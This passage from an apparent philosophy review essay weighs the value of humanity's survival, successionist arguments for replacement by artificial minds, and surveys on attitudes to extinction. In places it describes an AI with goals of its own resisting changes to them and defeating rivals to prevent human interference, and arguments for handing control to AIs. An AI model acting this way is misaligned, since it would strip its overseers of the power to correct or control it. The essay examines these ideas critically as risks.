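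Critics argue that people could probably stop only the milder disasters. Suppose that half the terrible futures are worth -10, because decent people made an honest mistake, and half are worth -50, because a cruel regime took power permanently. The average is still -30. If people corrected all the honest mistakes and none of the cruel regimes, r would be 50 per cent, far above the 22 per cent threshold. But the expected value of survival would rise only from -2 to -0.5, because this would prevent only a sixth of the expected harm. The threshold therefore has to be a share of the harm, since counting futures makes the option look more valuable than it is.

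Nobody can measure that share. If the worst futures come mainly from tyrants or from machines that nobody controls, the share may be close to zero. If they come mainly from carelessness, as factory farming did, campaigners might achieve a good deal, since they can sometimes shame or outvote careless people. Indifference seems much easier to cure than malice, though Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the two together. A share of 22 per cent is therefore possible, but relying on it would be rash.

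The threshold also depends on how heavily we weigh suffering. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, mentions a draft estimate that, given our uncertainty about morality, bad things such as suffering should count about four to ten times as much as good things such as happiness. If the terrible future contained as much suffering as the good one contained happiness, it would be worth between -40 and -100, and people would have to prevent between 42 and 77 per cent of the harm. But MacAskill expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, so he might well think a 30 per cent probability of the terrible future is too high.

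Some people would also give extra weight to the worst outcomes because they are the worst. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that even someone who judges acts only by their consequences may be cautious in this way, and that this caution sometimes favours an earlier end for humanity. In the example, someone who treated the 30 per cent chance of a terrible future as if it were 40 per cent would need r to be more than half. This is another reason not to rest the case for survival on option value alone, but it has little force for anyone who thinks killing is wrong whatever the expected total.

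### What the critics want instead

The critics think the option has some value. Rozendal allows for rare cases in which wise and capable people discover a good reason to stop and have no better way to improve things. Gloor, quoted in the forum post, thinks thoughtful descendants could reduce whatever risk of suffering remained after a long reflection. They might also discover something that changes the calculation, for example that leaving suffering unrelieved is a greater danger than causing it. And if they came to care mainly about creating happiness, they would probably create a lot of it, so survival would be better by their standards than it looks to us now.

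Gloor concludes that option value raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit". But he disputes the claim that option value is decisive even for people who think there is only a small chance, perhaps 1 to 20 per cent, that creating happiness matters as much as preventing suffering. He thinks the argument becomes highly relevant as that probability rises.

The critics don't want to make extinction more likely either. The forum post rejects that conclusion and argues for more work on improving the future humanity will have if it survives. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* looks for common ground in "non-extinctionist" efforts, since almost everyone agrees that less suffering is better, all else being equal. DiGiovanni suggests promoting a norm against actions that risk immense suffering, which would help later generations whatever else they value.

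These aims can still conflict. Knutsson (2025) warns in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* that measures against one risk may increase another, and that there are trade-offs between them. A bunker that keeps a few thousand people alive through a nuclear war makes humanity more likely to survive without making its future any kinder, while a treaty that dismantles the missiles might do both.

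### Conditions on steps that nobody can reverse

Part of the critics' objection is that it is usually too late to stop a terrible future once it has arrived, so people who care about it have to decide while they still have power. This favours leaving survival unconditional and requiring moral maturity before steps that nobody could reverse, above all settling other stars and fixing a society's values for good.

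Suppose that nearly all the good and harm in the example would come from settling other stars, and that the future of a humanity that stays near the Sun is worth roughly zero by comparison. Suppose also that humanity agrees not to leave until it passes a test. Even a poor test, which passes 90 per cent of the versions of humanity that would do well and 40 per cent of those that would do terribly, raises the expected value from -2 to 6.3 - 3.6, or +2.7.

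The test would have the same calculated value, +2.7, if humanity died out whenever it failed. But nobody has to die for humanity to stay at home, and humanity could then take the test again, so the good futures that the test wrongly held back would only be delayed. Of the four criteria of maturity, the capacity to correct mistakes seems the most useful here, because settlers would take any unnoticed mistakes with them.

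DiGiovanni explains that settling other stars is so hard to reverse because the distances between the new civilisations could leave them unable to act together on suffering or anything else. A settlement a thousand light years away would wait two thousand years for a reply from Earth, whereas a town on Mars would wait less than an hour. The condition could therefore allow towns on Mars, which might preserve humanity if a disaster struck the Earth, and still forbid expeditions to other stars.

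Values can also become permanent without anyone leaving Earth. DiGiovanni argues that an AI with goals of its own would have strong reasons to protect them, because it would judge every proposed change by its current goals. The first system that could defeat its rivals and prevent human interference might then set the course of the future for a very long time. A condition on lock-in would forbid building such a system even if its goals seemed excellent, because goals that seemed excellent in 1780 would probably have included respect for slave owners' property. The introduction to a February 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, also warns against making "errors we can’t yet see" permanent.

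### Who would enforce the wait?

The people who would do most harm among the stars are the least likely to wait for permission, and a single ship could break an agreement to wait. If there were a 1 per cent chance each century that someone left, the agreement would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years. To improve those odds, humanity would need an authority that could stop any group from leaving for hundreds of generations. Such an authority could also impose its own values on everyone, which the wait was supposed to prevent.

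*Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* accepts that people would have to lock in the period of reflection, and adds that they may have only a small window to do so. They could still leave its conclusions open, just as a constitution can forbid a third term for presidents without telling voters whom to elect. But presidents who command the army have sometimes ignored such limits.

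Delay also wastes energy, since stars burn whether or not anyone uses them. When an interviewer raised this, MacAskill answered that Earth has at least half a billion years left and that stars will shine for about a hundred trillion, so a million years is very little. A disaster during the wait is a more serious worry. If the risk were one in a thousand per century, and settling other stars would have removed it, waiting ten thousand years would reduce the future's expected value by almost a tenth. The wait would then be worthwhile only if reflection improved the future by more than about a tenth. Ten thousand years is also about four hundred generations, and people born midway through might reasonably ask why their ancestors' agreement should bind them.

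Her generation might also have worse values than ours. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill said that if history ran again, it would probably turn out morally worse, and that we could have lost the abolition of slavery, feminism, liberalism and democracy. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether a long reflection would then be dangerous, since a civilisation that has been lucky so far might slip back towards the average. MacAskill replied that moral progress isn't generally a random walk, because many forces act on what people believe. He is surely right, but some of those forces, such as governments that control what children learn, push people away from the truth. If the gains really were that fragile, it would be hard to keep them for ten thousand years.

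*Viatopia and Buy-In* is more hopeful that people would agree to wait. It argues that most people are satisficers, who stop wanting more once they have enough, and that advanced AI could easily give everyone more than enough. But the agreement has to restrain even the most restless people, and everyone else's contentment doesn't help much with that. Most Spaniards stayed at home in 1492, but the few who sailed were enough to begin Spain's colonization of the Americas.

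### A place to stop on the way

Recent proposals require less than ten thousand years of philosophy. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes a society on track for a future close to the best possible, even though its members don't yet know what that future would be. He compares them to lost travellers who climb to higher ground to look around. The long reflection is one possible version of this idea.

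MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two older approaches. Utopians choose a final destination, which their descendants usually find appalling. Followers of Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering" fix the most urgent problems first. MacAskill thinks this won't be enough if superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at everything) brings many huge problems at once. He borrows from John Rawls, who listed things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. For a society, MacAskill suggests a similar list: wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds that people should want to reflect on their values, and that better arguments should win out over time.

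The list overlaps with the criteria of moral maturity, but MacAskill treats it as a goal. Nobody has to certify that humanity has reached viatopia, and humanity forfeits nothing if it falls short. He also wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn, which is difficult to reconcile with keeping every option open.

For the nearer future, *Better Futures* lists four measures for keeping options open: preventing autocracy once AI matches human abilities, governing space, making explicitly temporary commitments, and slowing the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. A temporary commitment might be a ban on launches to other stars that lapses after fifty years unless governments renew it. *Why viatopia is important* describes MacAskill's similar idea of bootstrapping, in which a global constitutional convention keeps extending its deadline as people discover more that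 they should consider. Forethought published his paper *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* in January 2026. In the interview the following month, he also discussed why a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor building it.

Short terms would address the objection of the woman in the two-hundredth generation, because her own contemporaries would decide whether to keep waiting. Supporters of waiting would also need to persuade only the next convention, rather than every government for ten thousand years. The rule for what happens when a deadline passes without agreement would then matter a great deal. If anyone may launch, the people most eager to leave need only block the renewal, but if nobody may launch, a government that profits from the delay can keep everyone at home for ever by refusing to agree.

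## Giving way to a better successor

People who want humanity to wait before settling other stars assume that humans will still exist when the wait is over. Some people think humanity should use the time to build its own replacement. They accept a comparative worth condition, on which humanity should continue only if nothing better could take its place. Even if humanity closed every factory farm and abolished war, it would fail this condition if engineers could build something better. Successionism is the view that humanity should give way to artificial minds if they would be better or more valuable than we are.

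### Shiller's case for replacement

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction once people can design artificial creatures with much better lives than ours. His argument has five premises.

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
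2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out humanity's vices and weaknesses.
3. If we can make later generations much better off, and the cost to us is comparatively low, we ought to do it, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. The land, energy and effort that support human lives could support better lives if we spent them on artificial creatures.
5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort.

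Shiller assumes that artificial minds could be conscious, though he sketches a reason to think so. If neurons control everything we do, and engineers can copy what neurons do, then engineers could build creatures that act just as we do. It would then be hard to deny that these creatures have experiences.

Shiller argues at more length for the third premise, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. Most people think it would be wrong to go on warming the planet for a small profit, even though the decision affects who will be born and the victims will therefore owe their existence to it. Shiller thinks that anyone who accepts this duty not to harm future generations must also accept a duty to benefit them. Suppose that one policy leads to a generation with a wellbeing of 60, and another leads to different people with a wellbeing of 80. Nobody in the first group could have had 80, so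 choosing the first policy doesn't make anyone worse off. A duty not to harm the future can then only mean that we shouldn't choose 60 when we could have had 80, and a duty to benefit the future means the same thing. He adds that almost every large policy does some harm in the distant future. If we had no reason to benefit later generations, nothing could make up for that harm, and hardly anything we did would be permissible.

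This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on total utilitarianism. Somebody will live on Earth whether or not replacement happens, so Shiller doesn't have to show that adding happy beings to an empty world makes it better. But people who accept the principle for two possible human generations may still deny that it applies when one of them isn't human.

Shiller's list of human shortcomings includes joint pain, failing minds and death as well as cruelty and bias. A kind woman's arthritis therefore counts against humanity, because it makes her life worse than it might have been. On his version of the comparative condition, humanity can lose its place to a better successor through no fault of its own.

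He rejects force and suicide as means of replacement, and imagines each generation being smaller than the last until nobody is left. The last people needn't be lonely, since they would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether anyone has an obligation to take part, and says only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should also eradicate all animal life and give its resources to artificial creatures, because life in the wild involves so much suffering.

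Shiller answers three objections. The first is that struggle and failure make life deeper. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections are good for them, including gambling problems or bad luck in love, and that evolution is very unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery. The second is that we should improve human beings instead. He thinks it will be easier to start from scratch than to repair human bodies, which weren't designed for it, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. The third is that humanity adds to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied than we are, and that we could keep a token number of people in small communities if diversity required it.

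Shiller's last concession matters more than he suggests, because a humanity that survives in small communities isn't extinct. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have discussed a similar compromise. Digital minds with an enormous capacity for happiness would get 99.99 per cent of all resources, and humans the other 0.01 per cent. Even if those minds produced ten times as much wellbeing as people do from the same resources, the compromise would reduce total wellbeing by less than a ten-thousandth, compared with giving them everything. Shiller's premises may support a much smaller humanity, but they give almost no additional reason to end it.

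The comparative condition would also apply to the successors. If human lives rate 60 out of 100, the first artificial creatures rate 80, and engineers can build creatures that rate 90 twenty years later, then by Shiller's reasoning the creatures at 80 should stop making more of themselves. It might be better to wait twenty years than to replace everyone twice.

Shiller accepts that readers may treat his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. They could deny that artificial minds are possible, that we could ever recognise them, or that we owe future generations much. They could also hold that something in humanity is irreplaceable.

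### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who runs an AI market research firm, organises symposia about what he calls a "worthy successor". He thinks the goal of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that people "would gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life". About a hundred guests attended one symposium, according to a WIRED article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

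Faggella thinks such a successor must be conscious and have what he calls autopoiesis. Biologists use this word for how living things continually make and maintain themselves, but he uses it for the ability to keep evolving and generating new kinds of experience. In a January 2026 conversation published by NonZero Newsletter (2026), he and the writer Robert Wright also discussed which kinds of succession to avoid. So he doesn't think a machine would deserve to replace us just because it could defeat us.

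Faggella and Shiller would sometimes choose different successors. Shiller wants creatures whose lives go well for them, so a planet of contented beings who never discovered anything new could satisfy him. Faggella would presumably find them unworthy, and might prefer an intelligence that was often unhappy but kept developing new abilities.

Neither of Faggella's two traits is moral, since a conscious and endlessly inventive torturer would have both. He can exclude such a torturer only by requiring that a successor be wise, or because nobody would gladly prefer it, and then those requirements, rather than the two traits, mainly determine which successors qualify.

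In an episode called *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, his interview series, The Trajectory, describes its subject as the kinds of intelligence that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Another episode, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, features the cosmologist Martin Rees, who believes humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligent design. Taken literally, that title sets far too low a standard, since cows are conscious and hardly anyone thinks we should hand the world over to them. Being a stepping stone doesn't oblige anyone to leave either, just as parents don't have to die when their children grow up.

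### The cost to people already alive

However good the successors' lives would be, nobody would be entitled to kill the people already here. Shiller agrees, but it is hard to see how humanity would end without some kind of pressure. If 99 per cent of people agreed to have no children, the other 1 per cent would still be 80 million people. If each generation of their descendants were twice as large as the last, there would be eight billion people again within seven generations.

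Without using violence, artificial creatures or the people who favoured them could stop humans from having children, by buying up land and electricity until ordinary couples could no longer afford to raise a child. But this would seriously harm living people, who could reasonably object. Shiller says a right to reproductive autonomy may protect people who want natural children. If it does, humanity will probably continue for as long as some people want them.

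Shiller's principle requires sacrifices only when they are "comparatively" small, which could mean small relative to the benefit or small for the people who make them. On the first reading, a utopia lasting a million years would make any sacrifice look small, including the death of everyone alive. Shiller evidently doesn't mean that, since he says humanity must be able to die out in relative comfort. But on the second reading, the argument doesn't apply to anyone who badly wants children, because giving up a family would be one of the greatest sacrifices of their lives.

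On the contractualist view that Finneron-Burns defends, replacing humanity would wrong nobody if everyone freely agreed to it. Replacement would then be permissible, but people who preferred to continue would do nothing wrong either.

### History and attachment

*Why I am not a successionist* accepts that our distant descendants may differ from us as much as we differ from our ape ancestors, but objects to our being replaced by beings that are not our descendants. In the author's example, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas might be better than anything the chimpanzees would have become, but the chimpanzees would have no part in that future. The author would rather see our own descendants spread to other planets, even if they did so more slowly and with less total welfare.

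The sterilisation makes the llamas' behaviour look worse than anything Shiller recommends. And if people design artificial minds, teach them with human writing and bring them up in human company, those minds might be more like adopted children than llamas. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly because they would continue the collective afterlife that Scheffler thinks we depend on. A physicist might be glad that machines will finish her work, but a man who hopes his great-grandchildren will farm the same valley probably wouldn't find machines much consolation.

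*Alignment and succession* compares successionists to someone who wants to replace a forest with plastic plants that have more of every property he values in real ones. One commenter replied that a plastic forest would obviously be worse, asked how hard the author had tried to imagine a better one, and pointed out that most American forests have been logged several times and look very different from how they once did. This is a fair reply, because the plastic plants seem to lack what makes a forest worth having, whereas Shiller's creatures are supposed to have everything that makes a life worth having. But some people who love a particular wood wouldn't exchange it even for a better living one. Cohen's bias in favour of existing value would support them, within limits.

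In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) take the firmer position that human beings collectively have absolute intrinsic value, because they are sentient, conscious and rational, and that we should preserve them. They consider a successor only if something like climate change or an incurable virus threatens to end humanity anyway, in which case the successor would not be displacing us. Their reason for valuing humanity would apply equally to artificial creatures with the same traits, so it doesn't show that humans are worth more. But if the value is absolute, replacing either kind with the other can still be wrong.

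Shiller thinks that attachment to our species is a bias, like attachment to our own sex or race. Singer gave the same answer to Williams's story about visitors who want humanity removed. Critics of successionism also offer a psychological explanation. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and that people find relief in ideas that present replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Both explanations may be partly true, but a belief can be correct even if people hold it for psychological reasons, so neither side can win the argument by explaining why the other believes what it does.

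### Would the successor feel anything?

If artificial creatures weren't conscious, replacing humanity with them would prevent all the happiness people might have had and create none in its place. Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether they were conscious. A machine that has learned from millions of human descriptions of joy and grief can produce convincing descriptions of feeling them whether or not it does.

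Someone who simply maximises expected value can accept successionism while uncertain whether the successors would be conscious. Suppose that a world full of people is worth 1, and a world full of machines is worth 100 if they are conscious and nothing if they aren't. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they are conscious, the expected value of replacement is 10. A strict maximiser would therefore give the Earth to machines that probably feel nothing, which most people would take as a reason not to be strict maximisers. The example also overstates the case for replacement, because it leaves out the possibility that the machines might be conscious and miserable.

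But even a strict maximiser should want to keep some people alive. Reserving a ten-thousandth of all resources for human beings would reduce total value by about 0.01 if the machines were conscious. If the machines turned out to feel nothing, and the remaining people could take back the Earth, the reserve would save a world worth 1. The reserve would therefore be worth having if the chance that the machines felt nothing were more than about 1 per cent. This works only if people find out the truth and the machines let them act on it, so a successionist who took the danger seriously would also want people to keep some control.

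*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) examines a related problem for theories that base moral standing on sentience. If enough insects or AI systems are sentient, such theories may require sacrificing human beings for them. The problem would remain even with a perfect test for consciousness, because if a theory adds up sentient beings' interests, the interests of enough insects or AI systems could still outweigh those of humans.

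### Makers who judge their own product

Faggella's definition requires people to prefer the successor gladly, but it leaves open which people. If engineers and investors decide, they will be judging something they built and hope to profit from. They may also have bad taste. Breeders gave bulldogs flat faces because people admired the look, and many bulldogs now struggle to breathe. Shiller assumes that designers can leave human vices out of a successor, but the designers have human vices themselves, and a persuasive successor could help convince them that they had succeeded.

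AI Frontiers quotes the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly. He may be right about well-designed systems, but people would still have to decide which systems were reflective enough before giving up the power to reverse that decision.

An essay in Forethought's newsletter responds to the worry that AIs pursuing the good might create something alien to human values. It argues that the future will probably be far from ideal anyway, so handing control to AIs only has to be better than the alternative. It also argues that human values will change enormously over long periods whatever we do. Finally, on many philosophical views, what is valuable is what we would want after ideal reflection, so the result might seem alien only because we haven't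 reflected enough.

These replies have some force, but we could instead wait and learn more before deciding. Gradual changes in values also give people a chance to object, which they would lose if they handed over control permanently. The essay also suggests a deal in which present human values govern the space around us while AIs use distant regions to create as much value as possible. This is more attractive than replacement because humanity would continue while still leaving most of the universe to AIs.

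### The public debate

Successionism was familiar in the technology industry before most people had heard of it. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error, said that "we should not resist succession". He came very close to the comparative worth condition on another occasion when, according to AI Frontiers, he said that human extinction would be OK if humanity were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

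In June 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it. When Douthat then asked whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes, and went on to talk about radically transforming human beings. The hesitation is weak evidence that he wants humanity replaced, but it attracted attention because few people expected the question to be difficult.

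Elon Musk has changed how he talks about the same possibility. In 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that we weren't "just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts up a computer and then hands over to the operating system. In October 2026, International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* reported that he had recast this warning, saying humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth. He still expressed concern about AI safety. The remark doesn't amount to a call for extinction, because someone can hope both that machines will spread beyond Earth and that people will survive.

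Sigal Samuel brought the movement to a wider audience in her Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). She describes a worthy successor symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella told him that he was probably in "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Samuel calls for a new humanism to oppose the successionists. In a Vox podcast interview about the article, she also discussed how much their vision borrows from old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence.

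In September, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in AI Frontiers that successionists come in two kinds. Accelerationists want more intelligence and energy use in the universe and see AI as the next step in evolution. Total utilitarians might favour AIs if the AIs could be much happier than people. Hendrycks cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 5 per cent of AI professionals accept human extinction because they think AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10 per cent because they think it will be morally superior. These are one person's estimates, so they give only a rough idea of how common such views are.

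Hendrycks considers the utilitarians more dangerous because their view sounds compassionate. He concedes that perhaps none of the influential people he names want humanity to die out, but he fears they would accept the risk. For example, if voters decided to keep AI under human control, utilitarians inside a company might still release a system that could seize power, because they expected it to create more happiness. Much of his evidence that such people have influence is their careers, friendships and marriages within effective altruism, which shows that they know one another but not what they would do in his example.

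He recommends a theory called Eigenism, under which we should care about others' wellbeing in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. Parents could then put their children first, and humanity could care about AIs without giving way to them.

Some effective altruists welcomed the criticism. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on their forum, called the article excellent and well informed, and said that effective altruists needed an answer ready. One commenter complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality merely because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes, and pointed out that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. Another worried that Eigenism might justify sexism and racism, since people often feel closer to members of their own sex or race.

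These are reasonable objections to Eigenism, but they don't answer Hendrycks's main worry. Even if impartial utilitarianism is true, it doesn't follow that a few employees may risk everyone else's lives by acting on it. Similarly, a surgeon who is right that an operation would help still needs the patient's consent.

Torres (2026) thinks the whole debate is too narrow. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* mentions Samuel's article and another by the statistician Olle Häggström, and argues that the term “AI successionism” hides a much wider wish to replace humanity. Successionists would let separately created machines displace us. Many other people in Silicon Valley reject this but hope to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres counts both groups as pro-extinctionist, because in either case *Homo sapiens* would probably disappear. But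 the second group does want humanity to survive if “humanity” is defined to include our transformed descendants.

Torres's examples include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that people must merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital minds might someday help humanity overcome its physical limits. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. Torres's case against Amodei therefore rests on a prediction that posthumans would see no reason to keep ordinary people, who would be useless to them and use up resources. Humanity's record with less powerful species only partly supports this prediction. People have driven many animals to extinction, but they also spend a great deal of money keeping giant pandas alive.

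## How the question of worth affects decisions about extinction risk

A finance minister has to decide whether to pay for vaccine factories before she knows whether machines would be better successors to humanity than our descendants. Asking what humanity is worth could still help her spend the money well by making her notice things she would otherwise take for granted, or it could lead her to judge humanity's past when she should be thinking about its future.

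### What the question brings to light

Many arguments for preventing extinction multiply a small reduction in risk by an enormous number of future people. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad quotes Bostrom's estimate that ten million billion more people could live on Earth over the next billion years. Bostrom inferred that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. This assumes that the future lives would be good. If they were equally bad instead, the same calculation would make lowering the risk an equally large harm.

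MacAskill defends the assumption partly on the grounds that people rarely harm others as an end in itself. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept this but reply that it is easier to harm than to help. For example, a careless person can poison a river in an afternoon, and cleaning it can take twenty years. So accidents tend to do harm, and people who are only trying to benefit their families tend to hurt strangers in the process. Persson and Savulescu also doubt that concern for the distant future will become permanent while people remain so partial to themselves and those close to them.

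Asking about worth also makes it harder to ignore animals. Economists usually measure the benefit of preventing a pandemic in years of human life, which leaves out the welfare of chickens. Judging whether humanity behaves well enough to continue requires considering the chickens, as well as any conscious machines that people might one day put to work. Someone who then concludes that the future will probably be mediocre has a reason to spend more on improving it, as in MacAskill's model of surviving and flourishing.

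But a planner could do all this by asking how good the future will be for everyone in it. She could count the welfare of chickens without deciding whether the people who eat them deserve to survive. Talking about worth mainly makes the question more provocative, and hardly anyone would have sent May hate mail if he had forecast average future welfare instead.

### How people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether ordinary people agree with Parfit that the death of everyone would be much worse than the death of nearly everyone. In their main experiment, they randomly divided 1,251 British participants into five groups. One group compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that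 order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. Those who chose the latter counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

The other four groups answered the same questions about altered outcomes. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, the researchers reminded participants that humanity could recover from losing 80 per cent of its members and go on to a long future, but not from losing everyone. In the last version, humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a world "better than today in every conceivable way", without wars, crime or sadness. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and repeated the first and last versions with 196 Oxford students. The table gives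 the share of participants with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50 of 213 (23%) | 27 of 144 (19%) | 24 of 65 (37%) |
| Zebras | 98 of 221 (44%) | 55 of 159 (35%) | not tested |
| Sterility | 97 of 208 (47%) | 44 of 153 (29%) | not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 97 of 193 (50%) | 58 of 147 (39%) | not tested |
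| Utopia | 165 of 215 (77%) | 105 of 157 (67%) | 63 of 82 (77%) |

The sterility version made no statistically significant difference among the Americans, but the utopian version had a large effect in all three samples. Schubert and colleagues also tested 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version, as did 35 of 37 in the utopian version. Most therefore found it uniquely bad even without being told that the future would be wonderful, perhaps because they already assumed it. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 143 said extinction would be bad, and the better they expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction was (a correlation of 0.51).

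In both countries, a short reminder about the long term roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. A pollster could report that a small minority or a large majority of the public holds this view, depending on how she described the outcomes.

It is less clear that the participants were thinking about moral worth. The utopian description includes happiness and a very long future as well as peace and an end to crime, and it adds that human knowledge and culture would disappear if everyone died. Someone who cares only about happiness could respond as strongly as someone who thinks humanity must earn its future. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to describe a happy but cruel humanity, but none of the five versions describes a bad future.

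Some of the people whose views would be most interesting here were also never asked the second question. In the plain version, 44 of the 257 British participants were left out because they gave an unexpected ranking. Some of them may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to struggle on in the ruins. If we count everyone with an unexpected ranking as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British figures fall to 19 per cent for the plain version and 67 per cent for the utopian one, so the effect remains.

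These findings cannot settle who is right about extinction. The reminder may have corrected an oversight, as Schubert and colleagues suggest, or it may have nudged participants towards the answer the researchers seemed to want. Participants who did better on a test of careful reasoning were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, but people who reason carefully can still start from a mistaken premise.

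Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In each of three samples, 66 to 70 per cent said that extinction within about a century would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to be 30 per cent before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The Chinese medians were 15 and 40 per cent.

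The researchers then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a threat to a city of a million people. This lowered the median chance of extinction that they thought would justify making its prevention the top priority from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. But when they had to choose between preventing extinction and things such as health care and education, they favoured prevention no more than the other half did. In another experiment, a short course in calculating expected value had no effect on priorities either. So a description of a wonderful future might make extinction seem worse without making people want to spend more on preventing it. Coleman and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison between 80 and 100 per cent, so their results aren't evidence for or against the effect of the utopian version.

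### From forecast to verdict

People making decisions about extinction risk need to know how humanity is likely to behave if it survives, much as a parole board needs to know what a prisoner will do if released. Talk of humanity's worth tends to direct them instead to what humanity deserves for its past, which is closer to a sentencing judge's question. It can also make them fatalistic, because nothing anyone does now will change the past, whereas closing factory farms would improve humanity's likely future conduct.

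A parole board has good reason to read about a prisoner's crime, but it also wants to know his age and whether he finished the course he started last year. Someone who has already condemned humanity has little reason to look for similar evidence about its future, such as how quickly countries are banning cages for farm animals. It is therefore fair to criticize people who infer a bad future directly from humanity's guilt, but not people who treat its past as evidence.

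The word "humanity" can mislead, because it makes eight billion people sound like one person. Ord attributes civilisational virtues, such as patience and unity, to humanity as if it were a single agent. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts that acquiring these virtues would make humanity anywhere near safe enough. He argues that if all countries united, the largest would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as before, and so at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. He thinks a very long future would require a far bigger change. He also expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

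Speaking of humanity as one agent also hides who creates the danger. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) mainly blame military-industrial complexes, enormous technology firms and powerful states. If a virus escaped from a weapons laboratory, it would be odd to conclude that humanity was reckless, since most people would never have heard of the laboratory.

Still, imagining humanity as one person with a long life ahead has some use, because it may help people see that they share the task of preventing extinction with their descendants. Nobody can prevent extinction alone, so governments have to act together, and so do generations. Thorstad points out that for humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting another billion years, the risk of extinction would have to fall to one or two in a million per century and stay there. However, the image gives no reason to blame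 all people for what some of them do.

Some people may also see the question of worth as a reason to delay action on extinction risk. If there is no agreed test of moral maturity and nobody has the authority to apply one, a government that waited for a verdict would never act. Ambulance crews don't judge a patient's character before treating him. At Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe per century, fifty years of deliberation would carry about a 9 per cent chance of one.

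Cremer and Kemp suggest separating the study of what could kill everyone from the ethics of whether that would be bad, and from the ethics of how societies should live. This would avoid the delay. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path without taking a position on how people should treat hens. Deciding how much to spend on deflecting the asteroid does involve ethics, but a person who holds the priority condition can use a rough estimate this year and revise it next year, as governments do in most areas of policy.

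### Motives for mass harm

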